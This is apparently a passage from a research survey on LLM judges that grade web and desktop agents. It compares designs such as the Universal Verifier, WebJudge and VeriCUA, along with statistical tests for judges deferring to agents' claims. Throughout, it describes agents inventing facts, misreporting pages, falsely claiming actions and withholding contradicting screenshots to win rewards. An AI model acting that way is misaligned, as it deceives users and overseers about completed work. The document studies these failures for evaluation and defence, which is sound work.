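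Sui, Zhao and colleagues reprinted the prompt with the belief clause intact in *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* (May 2026). They gave it to a newer judge, GPT-5.4-mini, along with up to five screenshots, for tasks from WebVoyager and Mind2Web. In their system, AutoMMemo, a language model writes programs that store an agent's past runs and retrieve useful parts of them for new tasks. The judge's verdicts determine each program's score, and the scores guide the search for better programs.

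The clause could do more harm here than in a benchmark. An agent with a memory might answer from an earlier run without opening the current page, and the judge is instructed to believe answers that the screenshots don't mention. The search could then favour programs that encourage this shortcut. Sui and colleagues report large gains on web tasks, 19 points on average for an agent built on Qwen3-VL-32B, but they don't test whether any of the gains came from unsupported answers.

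### One run under each rule

Suppose a user asks what a museum's family membership costs. The agent visits the membership page and answers that it costs $95 a year. The judge receives five screenshots, which show the membership benefits but not the price table further down the page.

The agent may have scrolled down to the table on the page and read the price, in which case the screenshot exists but the judge didn't receive it. Or the agent may have guessed. The table shows the verdict each rule implies.

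| What the agent did | What the judge receives | WebVoyager rule | WebGym rule | Universal Verifier rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the price | Five screenshots without the price | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Guessed the price | Five screenshots without the price | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Read the price | All screenshots | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Guessed the price | All screenshots | Pass | Fail | Fail |

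With the five screenshots, no rule can separate the honest agent from the guesser, because the judge sees the same thing in both cases. The WebVoyager rule passes both, and the two stricter rules fail both. With all the screenshots, the stricter rules get both right. The WebVoyager rule still passes the guess, because the agent never reached the price table and no screenshot contradicts it. More screenshots change this rule's verdict from pass to fail only when they show that the agent was wrong.

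The rules imply these verdicts, but a real judge may not follow the rules. WebGym and the Universal Verifier both choose screenshots from the whole run, so they should miss the price table less often than a judge that sees only the last five screenshots.

The guess might also be correct, and then the user has the right price even though the agent never checked it. Nam and colleagues deal with this by scoring three things separately. For each task *t*, *s*(*t*) is 1 if the answer appears to complete the task, *e*(*t*) is 1 if the agent saw the evidence that the task requires, and *g*(*t*) is 1 if that evidence supports the answer's main claims. Otherwise each is 0. Averaged over all tasks, they give

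- task success rate = mean of *s*(*t*)
- evidence success rate = mean of *s*(*t*) × *e*(*t*)
- grounded success rate = mean of *s*(*t*) × *e*(*t*) × *g*(*t*)

A correct guess raises only the first rate. The gap between the first two rates therefore measures how often an agent gives a good-looking answer without having seen the necessary evidence. Separate rates are more informative than a single verdict, but anyone using a training method that needs one reward must still choose between the three.

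Now suppose the agent reports that the museum has no family membership. The WebVoyager rule would pass this answer too. The Universal Verifier would probably treat it as an omission, because museums commonly offer such memberships and the screenshots don't show the whole page. Rosset and colleagues' table of claim types doesn't clearly cover the case where the agent read every relevant page and there really was no family membership. An omission requires the agent to have missed something, and an acceptable inference from absence requires the missing thing not to be commonly known.

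*SmartSnap* (2025) has a much harsher rule for such answers. Its judge must immediately fail any run in which the agent reports that the task is impossible or that the information can't be found. This stops agents from giving up early by calling a task impossible, but it also fails agents whose reports are correct, like those Yang and colleagues wanted to reward on their impossible tasks.

### How complete the evidence is

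How suspicious a missing claim is depends on how much of the run the judge can see. Let *u* be the share of claims that the agent invented and *c* the share of its genuine claims, those it read from a page, that appear in the judge's screenshots. If the screenshots neither show nor contradict any of the invented claims, the chance that a missing claim is genuine is

P(genuine | missing) = (1 − *u*)(1 − *c*) / ((1 − *u*)(1 − *c*) + *u*)

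If an agent makes 100 claims and invents 20 of them, and the screenshots cover 95% of what it read, then 4 genuine claims and all 20 invented ones are absent from the screenshots. An absent claim therefore has only a 17% chance of being genuine. If the screenshots cover half of what the agent read, 40 genuine claims are absent and the chance rises to 67%. In this example, the belief rule makes fewer errors than the strict rule when coverage is below 75%, and more when it is above.

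That comparison treats both errors as equally bad. In this example, if passing an invented claim does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a genuine one, the strict rule is better at any level of coverage. Training may well be such a case, for the reason Yang and colleagues gave, especially in WebGym, where Bai and colleagues train the agent only on runs that pass. Under the belief rule, *u* could also rise during training, as the agent learns that a plausible price gets the same reward as one it has looked up.

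But a strict judge is also more likely to reject an honest response the longer it is. If the response contains *n* claims and each has an independent chance *c* of appearing in the screenshots, it passes WebGym's claim check with probability *c*ⁿ. When *c* is 95%, a response with one claim passes 95% of the time, and one with ten claims passes about 60% of the time. Real claims aren't independent, since one screenshot can show several of them, so the actual drop is probably smaller. Still, training under this rule would reward an agent for leaving out useful details, and the agent would learn less from tasks that require long answers.

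Giving the judge every screenshot doesn't guarantee full coverage either. When the WebVoyager agent opens a PDF, He and colleagues' software extracts the text and passes it to the agent, but the judge receives only screenshots. An accurate answer from page 12 of the PDF could appear in none of them. The belief clause is easier to defend here because the judge is bound to miss some of what the agent read.

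A judge can also miss evidence that is in its prompt. Nam and colleagues' judge first turns the screenshots into a list of written observations and then checks the agent's claims against the list. Its agreement with human labels ranged from 89% to 97% with these lists, compared with 58% to 72% when it worked directly from the images. But in one run, a product photo supported the agent's answer and the list left out the relevant visual details. A strict rule would penalize the agent for such omissions too.

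A judge needs the most complete evidence when it infers that something is absent. A single screenshot can confirm a price, but to confirm that a website has no booking form, the judge needs to know which pages the agent opened and how far it scrolled. If it sees only five screenshots from a long run, it can't tell whether the site has no form or the screenshots just don't show it.

### What WebGym's tests show

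Bai and colleagues tested their judge on 80 runs with human labels, comparing a version that received the rubric with one that received only the task. The rubric raised accuracy and precision for all three judge models they tried, GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma3-27B. Recall fell slightly for the Qwen model and more for GPT-4o, which they attribute to overly strict rubrics.

Both versions of the judge, with and without the rubric, appear to include the claim check, so comparing them doesn't test it. In the example Bai and colleagues give, the user asked which food groups the Whole30 diet eliminates and why. The agent listed the groups correctly but gave only general reasons, such as identifying food sensitivities. The version without a rubric compared the response with the screenshots, found the reasons supported and passed the run. The version with the rubric treated the reasons as a separate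 requirement, found that the screenshots didn't verify them and failed the run, as the human annotator had.

So two judges checking claims against the same screenshots disagreed about whether one claim was supported. Telling a judge to verify every claim may do little if the judge accepts loosely related text as verification. The rubric seems to have helped here by making the judge look for a reason for each food group, but this is a single example, chosen to show the rubric's advantage.

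The training results don't isolate the effect of the claim check either. The agent's success rate on unfamiliar websites rose from 26.2% to 42.9%. Bai and colleagues measured how much of this gain depended on the mix of tasks, the step limit, the agent's memory prompt and a penalty for repeated actions, but they didn't train an agent without the claim check. The case for the check as a training reward therefore rests only on the general argument that false positives do more harm than false negatives.

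### Getting the missing evidence

A judge can sometimes ask for more evidence before accepting or rejecting a claim. In *MemGUI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, the judge can request screenshots of particular steps. For example, if the descriptions it has read don't mention a product's star rating, it can request the screenshot of the search results. It must then give a final verdict, and it fails the run if the key information is still missing. In the museum example, this would probably let the honest agent pass without helping the guesser, as long as the judge requested the right step.

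*Mind2Web 2* (2025) instead has the judge check each claim against the web page the agent cites for it. The judge gets the page's text and a screenshot, and the text can include a price table that the agent's own screenshots cut off. This check can confirm that the page supports the claim but not that the agent read it there, and a live page may have changed since the run.

*SmartSnap* requires the agent to submit screenshots that support its claim of success, and the judge fails the run if they are blurry or incomplete. A strict rule is fairer here because the agent's task includes showing the price table, and it can go back for a screenshot. But the agent chooses what the judge sees, so it could leave out a page that contradicts its claim.

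If no further evidence is available, the judge could return a third verdict. *WebRISE* (2026), which tests web pages written by AI models, lets its judge answer "uncertain" as well as yes or no. A benchmark for web agents could report uncertain runs separately to show how much its success rate depends on unverified claims. In training, the developer could leave these runs out, so that the agent is neither rewarded nor penalized because the judge lacked a screenshot. This would work only if the judge used the third option, and Andrade and colleagues' judge hardly ever did.

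## Which judge designs use the agent's report without trusting it?

A judge can treat the agent's report as a list of claims to check. There is direct evidence for two parts of this approach: writing down what success requires before reading the run, and turning the screenshots into written evidence before weighing the agent's claims. There is much less evidence for scoring each run twice or for warning the judge about the agent.

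### One task through the Universal Verifier

Rosset and colleagues illustrate their Universal Verifier with a run in which the user asks the agent to buy the best men's face wash, according to GQ or Men's Health, on Amazon. The judge first writes a rubric from that instruction alone. The criteria include identifying the face wash from one of the magazines, finding the same product on Amazon, and taking the purchase up to the last step before the order becomes binding. Another call checks whether any criteria depend on each other, so that the agent doesn't lose points twice for one mistake.

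The judge then scores the rubric from the agent's recorded actions and text, without any screenshots.

Next, the judge rates how relevant each screenshot is to every criterion. In the face wash run, screenshots 8 and 9 scored 9 and 10 for the magazine criterion and almost nothing for the others, while the last screenshot scored 10 for the purchase. The judge keeps the few highest-scoring screenshots for each criterion. When scores tie, it chooses later screenshots because they show a more recent state of the page. Once a criterion has a screenshot that scores above 7, the judge can drop earlier ones that score below 5.

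For each screenshot it keeps, the judge notes what the image shows about the criterion. It checks the rubric's assumptions against these notes and then rescores the whole rubric. This time, when the screenshots contradict the agent, the judge goes by the screenshots. In the face wash run, the agent lost a point because it had copied the name "Cardon" as "Caron".

The judge makes one more call to look for side effects that the user didn't ask for. In another run, the user wanted to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor, but the agent put the sensor in the cart. A rubric written in advance can't list every such mistake. Finally, the judge decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. This verdict is separate from the score, so a misspelt name can lower the score without failing the run.

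### Where the judge catches a false claim

If the agent claims an action it never took, the judge can detect this during the first scoring, because the record contains no such step. If the agent misreports a page's contents, the first scoring will probably accept the claim, but the judge should catch the error when it extracts the evidence and scores again. It did so with the captioning paper whose 2.8% gain the agent had reported as 6.2%. An invented fact is harder to catch because no screenshot contradicts it, so the judge has to detect that none of its notes support the claim.

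Rosset and colleagues do the first scoring without the screenshots because a judge that has them may use them to fill gaps in the agent's account. In the Brooklyn run, the names of the maps were on the screen, so a judge that saw them could easily credit the agent with delivering the list, even though it is clearly missing from the agent's text. The Universal Verifier treats a difference between the two scores as a sign of a possible hallucination and checks more closely.

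This makes sense, but the first scoring carries a risk because it relies on the agent's account, much as AgentTrek's judge does. Rosset and colleagues describe the second scoring as an update of the first, so if the model tends to keep a score it has already given, a false claim accepted in the first scoring could also be accepted in the second.

The judge can also lose the evidence before the second scoring. If it gives a low relevance score to the one screenshot that disproves a claim, it may never examine that screenshot.

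The outcome verdict is safer to use against false claims than the points. The judge awards points for good execution based on what the agent knew at each step, so an agent that makes a mistake and then acts sensibly on it can still earn most of them. The judge passed 20% of the Browserbase runs that people had failed for execution, compared with 8% of those they had failed for outcome.

### Why the rubric comes before the run

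Early versions of the Universal Verifier wrote the rubric and scored the run against it in a single call. Rosset and colleagues found that the model wrote lenient criteria that the run showed the agent could meet, or criteria modelled on what the agent had done. A language model's output depends on everything in its prompt, so including the run shapes the rubric. For the Brooklyn task, such a judge might check whether the agent opened the right page, which it did, but not whether it gave the user the list.

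Rosset and colleagues report this from experience, without figures. Andrade and colleagues measured something very similar. They found that most of the improvement from self-grounded verification came from writing the description of success in a separate call.

A rubric written from the task alone can include criteria the user never requested. One user wanted a live music event from Eventbrite and songs by its performers from Spotify. An early rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The run scored 5 out of 9 and failed, but it would have passed with 5 out of 6 without those extra criteria.

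The rubric writer also doesn't know what the website will offer. For example, a user may ask for the price of a window seat on a flight that doesn't exist. The Universal Verifier marks criteria that depend on such details as conditional and leaves them out of the score if the condition turns out to be false.

The judge in *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) inspects the application or the recording before writing the rubric, so that it knows, for example, where a notes app stores its files. Every mandatory requirement must still come from the user's instruction, and the judge may use what it has seen only to clarify a requirement or decide where to look for evidence. That rule might keep the rubric faithful to the instruction. However, the paper's main experiments compare whole judges, so they don't show whether reading the recording first makes the rubric more lenient.

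### What WebJudge's three steps contribute

WebJudge uses a simpler version of the same idea. It extracts the key points from the task description, selects the key screenshots, and then gives a verdict. Xue and colleagues leave out the agent's final response, so it can't influence the verdict, but the three steps would also be useful in a judge that reads it.

WebJudge writes the key points before it is given the run, so the agent can't influence them. The prompt forbids adding anything the task doesn't state, which should prevent invented requirements like the Spotify links. The same rule could lead the judge to miss obvious requirements the user left unsaid.

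WebJudge selects screenshots by having a model describe each one and rate its relevance from 1 to 5, then keeps those that score at least 3. The prompt for this step contains the task, the key points and one image, but none of the agent's words, so the agent's claims can't affect which screenshots are kept. The agent still chose which pages to visit, and the model can still misread them. The model's reasoning about each selected screenshot goes into the final prompt, including any mistakes it made.

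The last step protects against a different kind of deference, where the judge takes a command as proof that it worked. Under the instructions, a filter must visibly change the results, and some tasks require the agent to submit a form. If the agent selected a price range but never applied it, the run should fail. WebJudge can still be misled by an action history that includes the agent's own descriptions, as Operator's did.

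Xue and colleagues report results that suggest selecting screenshots helps, though they don't test the steps one at a time. As Operator's runs get longer, the WebVoyager judge and Pan and colleagues' judge agree less with human labels, while WebJudge's agreement stays fairly high even at 80 steps. This evidence is indirect because the judges also differ in other ways.

The other result comes from WebJudge-7B, a version in which a small model trained for the purpose selects the screenshots. Its average agreement with human labels was 87.0%, compared with 85.7% when o4-mini handled every step. On the three agents whose runs were not in the small model's training data, WebJudge-7B averaged 86.0% and the o4-mini version 84.1%. If o4-mini handled the other two steps in both versions, the gain comes from the screenshot selection alone. But on AgentRewardBench, WebJudge-7B had lower precision, at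 75.7% compared with 82.0%, so a larger share of the runs it judged successful had failed.

### A rule that the model can't ignore

The Universal Verifier relies on a model to follow an instruction that screenshots take precedence. Sun and colleagues put a similar rule into the software around the model.

VeriCUA labels every piece of evidence as attested or asserted. Files, database records and screenshots taken after an action are attested, while the agent's completion message, reasoning and recorded actions are asserted. The judge can use assertions to decide where to look, but never as proof that a requirement is met. Each finding must also cite a check that the judge ran, and the software rejects citations that match no check.

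The software then combines the findings by fixed rules. A requirement counts as met only with attested support, and as unmet only if separate checks refute it. A run succeeds if it meets every mandatory requirement and fails if any is unmet. Otherwise the judge can abstain. Given a message such as "your order has been placed", the judge would therefore look for the order, and the run wouldn't pass if it found nothing either way.

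Sun and colleagues tested VeriCUA on phone, desktop and scientific software, where it could inspect the device after the agent finished. It rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports of completion, more than either judge they compared it with. Some of those rejections may be abstentions, because the study counts abstentions as failures and VeriCUA abstained on 18% to 30% of runs, depending on the environment.

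Abstaining doesn't explain the whole improvement. On phone tasks, VeriCUA passed 8% of failed runs and 88% of successful ones, while a judge that made a single model call passed 15% and 70%.

The gain on web tasks is much smaller. When VeriCUA had only recordings of WebArena runs, it was right 82.7% of the time, compared with 81.3% for the next best judge. On 23% of these runs, its evidence was inconclusive, and it fell back on a verdict that a model had given in a single pass before the inspection began. The rule about assertions doesn't apply to that verdict. On a live website, a judge usually can't query the server's database either, so it may have only the recording.

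*NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that can inspect the agent's original workspace. For each criterion, the judge must report its evidence, its uncertainty and the checks it carried out.

### Cheaper changes to the prompt

All of these designs need software around the model. Some researchers change only the questions or instructions in a single prompt.

In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) ask their judge whether the agent repeated itself without making progress, whether it caused side effects, how efficiently it did the task, and, last, whether it succeeded. They say this order reduces confirmation bias because the judge has to consider possible problems before it gives a verdict.

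A judge that has just written that the agent looped could plausibly be less likely to accept the agent's closing message, since a judge that declares success first may then discount the loop. But Lù and Reddy never compare the two orders, and they state that they haven't measured their judge's false positive rate against human labels. The questions are also poorly suited to catching the failures that judges most often miss. For example, an agent that puts the wrong blanket in the cart in three steps hasn't looped, and the judge may not count the blanket as a side effect.

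Lù and Reddy did test another part of the judge's prompt, a hint about what success looks like, such as the user's comment appearing on the page. The model that writes the task also writes this hint before the agent starts, and the agent never sees it. When they removed the hints and judged 2,968 runs again, 632 verdicts changed.

It's unclear how the hints affected false positives. The paper describes 144 of the changed verdicts as runs that passed with the hint and failed without it. The other 488 would then have failed with the hint and passed without it, which would mean that the hints made the judge much stricter. But the paper also calls the 144 false positives that the hints helped to catch, which would mean that those runs failed with the hint and passed without it. Either way, nobody labelled these runs by hand to check which verdicts were right.

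Lù and Reddy also trained small agents on 600 runs selected with and without hints. The agents completed 37.8% and 35.4% of 381 test tasks, respectively. The difference is nine tasks, which could be due to chance.

Advani tested several prompt changes on the same customer-service conversations. One gave the judge a checklist of five completion criteria to verify, another made it go through the conversation turn by turn, and a third removed everything the agent had written, leaving the user's requests and the tool outputs. The table gives each judge's AUROC for separating false successes from real ones, where guessing scores 0.5.

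| Judge | Plain prompt | Checklist | Turn by turn | Agent's prose removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.494 | 0.458 | 0.545 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.576 | 0.590 | 0.605 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.538 | 0.500 | 0.479 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.517 | 0.535 | 0.545 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.522 | 0.513 | 0.550 |
| Average | 0.529 | 0.529 | 0.519 | 0.545 |

With about 200 conversations, each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so none of these changes clearly helped. Even when three of the judges were given the full task specification, the best of them reached only 0.632. AUROC would not change if a checklist made a judge equally stricter with every run, and customer-service conversations contain no screenshots to check. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that a checklist helps much when the judge has no better evidence to apply it to.

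Advani also tried a more specific warning on the AppWorld runs, telling judges that an agent can't have completed a task that requires a change if it only read data. GPT-4o's AUROC rose from 0.394 to 0.537, while those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama fell. These figures are hard to interpret because every run in the test had failed. The test compared false successes with admitted failures, so a judge that correctly failed them all could still score 0.5.

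Other prompts specify which source the judge should trust. *MyPCBench* (2026), a desktop benchmark, calls the judge once per criterion, with up to 200 screenshots, and instructs it to rely on what the screenshots and actions show. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) uses much of the same wording but reverses the ranking, treating the agent's messages and actions as primary evidence and the screenshots as secondary. It also has a separate rule for claims that appear only in the final message.

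The second ranking is easier to defend for desktop agents, whose records may include program output as well as the agent's prose. For a web agent, it could be a mistake. The agent that falsely wrote in its reasoning that it had applied a search filter would have given the judge primary evidence of success.

*Gaming the Judge* reports that, for web tasks, prompting techniques and additional computation make judges less susceptible to misleading reasoning but not immune to it.

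A warning may also have no effect because the judge overlooks it. The AI research agent that continued work on the Universal Verifier found that the model often failed to apply rules buried in about 1,800 lines of prompts. The agent added a mandatory field requiring the model to check particular rules by name before giving its verdict. Agreement with human labels improved, but the agent had made several other changes in the same round.

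### How much comes from each part of the Universal Verifier

Rosset and colleagues estimate that good rubric design alone produced about half of the gain in Cohen's kappa during development. Kappa rose from near zero to about 0.7 over 32 experiments, so the rubric's share would be roughly 0.35. They call the estimate anecdotal. It comes from one sequence of changes to one system, scored on the same 140 runs, and the rubric's share might have been different if the changes had been made in a different sequence. The estimate also combines several improvements to the rubric, so it doesn't isolate the effect of writing the rubric before reading the run.

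A separate test shows how much the choice of model matters for writing rubrics and for scoring with them. Seven models first scored runs against rubrics they had written themselves, then against rubrics written by GPT-5.2. The table gives the error rates for the outcome verdict on the in-house runs. It omits GPT-5.2 because its rubrics are the same in both conditions.

| Scoring model | False positives, own rubric | False positives, GPT-5.2's rubric | False negatives, own rubric | False negatives, GPT-5.2's rubric |
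|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 34% | 12% | 14% |
| o4-mini | 15% | 7% | 25% | 25% |
| o3 | 7% | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 5% | 3% | 21% | 24% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 12% | 15% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7% | 3% | 21% | 26% |

A better rubric writer helped when o4-mini did the scoring, with about four failed runs passed instead of nine, but made little difference with the other scoring models. The choice of scoring model mattered far more. With the same rubrics, GPT-4o passed a third of the failed runs and GPT-5.2 passed none. Every model wrote its rubrics under the same improved instructions, so these results don't contradict the estimate about rubric design. They do suggest that a designer who can afford a strong model for only one job should use it for scoring.

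Small differences in these tests mean little. With identical prompts, the Universal Verifier's kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.71, mainly because it wrote different rubrics each time.

Rosset and colleagues say that GPT-5.2 raised the older judges' kappa only modestly, and take this as proof that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design. In one place they credit the way it scores screenshots, and in another the rubric, the two rounds of scoring and the structured verdict. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, because the older judges lack all of those parts.

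No published test isolates the effect of scoring in two rounds. Rosset and colleagues don't report results without the first round, although the system already records a separate score for it. The case for including that round therefore rests on their argument about filling in gaps.

Extracting written evidence from screenshots is better supported, because Nam and colleagues' judge agreed with human labels far more often when working from written lists than directly from the images. The judge reads the agent's answer closely, but only to find out what to verify.

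### The designs compared

The call counts below are for a run with 47 screenshots and a rubric with three criteria, the example Rosset and colleagues use. Their judge needs three calls before it looks at any screenshots, 47 to rate them, 10 to extract evidence from the ones it keeps, and five to finish. Taking a majority vote would add more calls.

| Design | What the judge sees | How it checks a claim | Model calls | Evidence of benefit |
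|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier, by Rosset and colleagues | Actions, final response, best screenshots for each criterion | Scores with and without screenshots, which overrule the agent | 65 | Very few false positives overall; no test of the two rounds of scoring |
| WebJudge, by Xue and colleagues | Actions and key screenshots, no final response | Compares actions and pages with key points | 49 | 85.7% agreement with human labels; no test of single steps |
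| WebJudge-7B | Same as WebJudge | Same as WebJudge | 2, plus a small model run on each screenshot | 87.0% agreement, but lower precision on AgentRewardBench |
| Self-grounded verification, by Andrade and colleagues | Task and opening screenshot, then the whole run | Compares the run with a description written beforehand | 2 | Caught 71% of failed web runs instead of 47% |
| Evidence lists, by Nam and colleagues | Screenshots, final answer, list of required evidence | Matches each claim to an item seen on screen | Varies, in three stages | 89% to 97% agreement, compared with 58% to 72% from images alone |
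| VeriCUA, by Sun and colleagues | Recording, and the device itself where possible | Software bars the agent's word from counting as proof | Varies with the checks it chooses | Rejected about 80% of false reports on phones and desktops; small gain on web recordings |
| Success question last, by Lù and Reddy | Actions, reasoning, final page, first and last screenshots | Asks about loops, side effects and efficiency first | 1 | Asserted, not measured |
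| Checklist in the prompt, tested by Advani | The whole conversation | Tells the judge to verify five criteria | 1 | No clear gain on customer-service tasks |

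## How do you test a judge for deference before using it as a reward?

A judge with a low error rate can still defer to the agent, because the few failed runs it passes may all end in a confident closing message. To test for this, a developer can have the judge grade the same labelled runs several times, with a different part of the record removed each time.

### Grading each run four ways

The test needs runs that people have already labelled as successes or failures. The judge grades each run in all four versions below, with the same model and instructions throughout.

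| Version | What the judge doesn't see | What a changed verdict can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | Nothing is missing | Baseline for the comparisons |
| No final response | The closing message | The judge relied on the agent's claim, or it needed the answer |
| No stated reasoning | The text before each action | The judge relied on the agent's description of the page, or it needed to know why the agent acted |
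| No page state | Screenshots and page text | The judge had been checking the page |

If a judge gives nearly the same verdicts when you remove the page state, it is grading mostly from the agent's own account of the task, as GPT-4o mini seemed to do in Lù and colleagues' test.

Many agents deliver their final response inside their last action, so a developer who removes the response has to delete it from the action history too. A judge whose instructions mention a response may also mark a run as failed because the response is missing. Li's placebo, an unrelated message in the same place, helps separate the effect of the agent's claim from the effect of a missing response.

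Agents often make the same false claim in both their reasoning and their final response. Removing only one of these may not change the judge's verdict, so testing a fifth version with both removed is worth the extra calls.

Some verdicts also change by chance. Grading the full record twice shows how many change when the input is the same. When Rosset and colleagues graded their in-house runs three times with each of three judges, the false positive rates had standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.02. On the Browserbase runs, the Universal Verifier's false negative rate had a standard deviation of 0.07, or about one of the 17 successful runs.

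### Which runs to report separately

An average over all failed runs can hide deference, because a false claim of success in the agent's final response may turn a fail into a pass, while an honest admission of failure may do the opposite. The developer should therefore report failed runs in which the agent claimed success as a separate group.

Answer tasks and page-changing tasks also need separate results. If the judge fails a successful answer task once the response is hidden, that may be because the answer was hidden too. A changed verdict on a page-changing task is better evidence of deference, unless the site shows no sign of the change.

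This grouping can shrink a large dataset. Rosset and colleagues counted 946 failed runs in AgentRewardBench, but 663 ended because the agent ran out of steps. The agent stopped by itself in the other 283, and not all of those runs claimed success. The 663 runs presumably have no closing message to remove, so including them would make the effect of the final response look smaller than it is.

### McNemar's test on 200 failed runs

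Suppose a judge grades 200 failed runs in which the agent claimed success. It passes 50 of them when it sees the final response and 30 when it doesn't. The developer also records what happened to each run.

| | Passes without the response | Fails without the response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes with the response | 24 | 26 | 50 |
| Fails with the response | 6 | 144 | 150 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

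Hiding the response lowers the false positive rate from 25% to 15%. McNemar's test measures how easily chance could produce such a difference. It ignores the 168 runs that got the same verdict both times, because they contain no information about the effect of the response. If the response made no difference, each of the other 32 verdicts would be as likely to change one way as the other, like a coin toss. With *b* and *c* as the numbers of changes in each direction, the test statistic is

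χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (26 − 6)² / (26 + 6) = 12.5

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and a value of 12.5 or more about 0.04% of the time. When few verdicts change, calculating the coin-toss probability exactly is better. Here, a split at least as uneven as 26 to 6 has a probability of about 0.05%.

The test is powerful because it compares the two verdicts on each run. If the developer had treated the two sets of verdicts as separate samples of 200 runs, the same totals would have given a probability of about 1.2%. Based on the paired data, the 95% confidence interval for the drop in the false positive rate is about 5 to 15 percentage points.

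The 26 runs that passed only with the response may show deference, but some of those verdicts probably changed by chance. Chance should produce about as many changes in the other direction, so subtracting the six runs that passed only without the response gives a better estimate of how many false positives the response caused, which is 20. In some of those six, the response may have exposed a mistake. The 24 runs that passed both times need a different remedy, since the judge still passed them when the response was hidden.

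The developer also has to repeat the comparison on successful runs. Suppose the judge passes 80 of 100 successful page-changing runs when it sees the agent's response and 74 when it doesn't. Hiding the response then lowers recall by six points and the false positive rate by ten. If recall had fallen by more than the false positive rate, the response would have been helping the judge tell successful runs from failed ones.

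A test on a small dataset can easily miss an effect like this. At least six verdicts must change for the exact test to give a probability below 5%, even if they all change in the same direction. Rosset and colleagues' in-house set has about 59 failed runs. If verdicts changed at the same rates as in the example, about eight would change one way and two the other, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven 11% of the time. The test would probably miss a change that removed 40% of the false positives.

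You can't run the test from the totals alone. When Logeswaran and colleagues added the action history to their judge's input, about six more of Claude Computer Use's runs passed. If only those six verdicts changed, the probability of a split at least that uneven by chance is 3%. If seven changed to a pass and one to a fail, it is 7%. Researchers who publish such comparisons should therefore report how many verdicts changed in each direction.

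### Can people's labels be trusted?

The test treats the human labels as the truth, but an agent's account can mislead people too. AgentRewardBench's annotators, for example, read the agent's reasoning. They agreed on 89.3% of the GPT-4o agent's WebArena runs, which gives a kappa of about 0.78 if both annotators passed about 42% of those runs, as the published labels suggest. That is good agreement, but two people who read the same false statement can easily choose the same wrong label.

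Rosset and colleagues' expert disputed 8 of 30 success labels from this dataset. In one disputed run, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it opened one with a mobile screenshot. The success label looks more like an oversight by the annotator than deference to the agent.

With only 30 runs, the true share of disputed labels could be between about 14% and 44%. The expert was also applying the team's own guidelines. The 27% is the share of labelled successes that the expert considered failures, which is one minus precision, although Rosset and colleagues call it a false positive rate.

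Wrong success labels can hide deference. The agent's reasoning may mislead both the annotator and the judge into marking a failed run as a success. If the judge then marks the run as a failure once the reasoning is removed, it has corrected its mistake, but the test records a loss of recall.

The Browserbase annotators changed 34 of their outcome judgements, or 16.6%, after they read the Universal Verifier's reasoning. One annotator described a pattern of overlooking failures in the "last mile", such as information the agent never returned or claims that went beyond the evidence, and became more careful about "rewarding plausibility over verified completion". So people can give an agent too much credit for much the same reasons a model judge does.

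The annotators may have deferred to the verifier after reading its reasoning. Only one of the 34 changes went against its verdict. Pairs of annotators now agreed with each other on 82.5% of runs, up from 79.6%, but more of the labels were failures, which made chance agreement more likely. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, fell from 0.57 to 0.53. The annotators had moved closer to the verifier without becoming more consistent with each other.

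The published procedure has no control for whether the annotators were correcting mistakes or following the verifier. A control could show some annotators a deliberately wrong verdict with equally detailed reasons. If they changed their minds nearly as often as annotators who saw the verifier's actual verdict, labels given after seeing the verifier's output would be poor evidence of its accuracy.

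It is safer to have annotators label page-changing runs from the screenshots and actions before they read anything the agent wrote. For answer tasks, they need the final response but not the reasoning. On websites they host themselves, researchers can use server data to settle many cases without human judgement, as in Yin and colleagues' tests. A new annotator can also recheck the runs whose verdicts changed (only 32 in the example) without knowing how each verdict changed.

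### Choosing the runs

Bai and colleagues chose their 80 labelled runs so that their judge had passed nearly half of the runs at each difficulty level. This set can give a fair estimate of the judge's precision, which depends only on the runs it passed, but not a direct estimate of its false positive rate. In this set, the share of failed tasks that the judge passed depends on how many passed runs the researchers included. A test for deference therefore needs runs in which the agent failed, chosen by the developer without looking at the judge's verdicts.

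The developer should also keep these runs separate from those used to tune the judge's prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that a judge matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used for tuning, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories with the same prompt. A judge that has stopped deferring on the tuning runs might still defer when an agent words its claim differently.

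### From error rates to rewards

The judge's error rates show what kind of training signal it would give. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, then

precision = *p* × recall / (*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate)

Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of its runs. On CUAVerifierBench's in-house set, the WebVoyager judge on GPT-4o passes 76% of successful runs and 45% of failed ones. At those rates, 0.3 × 0.76 = 22.8% of all the agent's runs are successes that pass, and 0.7 × 0.45 = 31.5% are failures that pass. Precision is 22.8 / 54.3, or about 42%, so most of the rewarded runs are failures. For the Universal Verifier, the two shares are 20.4% and 0.7%, so its precision is about 97%.

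Precision changes as the agent improves, but another useful measure does not. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a fail earns 0, the average reward for a successful run equals the judge's recall, and the average reward for a failed run equals its false positive rate. The average reward gap between success and failure is therefore

reward gap = recall − false positive rate

This is 0.76 − 0.45 = 0.31 for the WebVoyager judge and 0.68 − 0.01 = 0.67 for the Universal Verifier. If an agent's success rate rises by ten percentage points, its average reward rises by 0.031 under the first judge and 0.067 under the second. The table gives the same calculations for every judge Rosset and colleagues compared on the in-house set.

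| Judge | Model | Precision if 30% of runs succeed | Precision if 10% succeed | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
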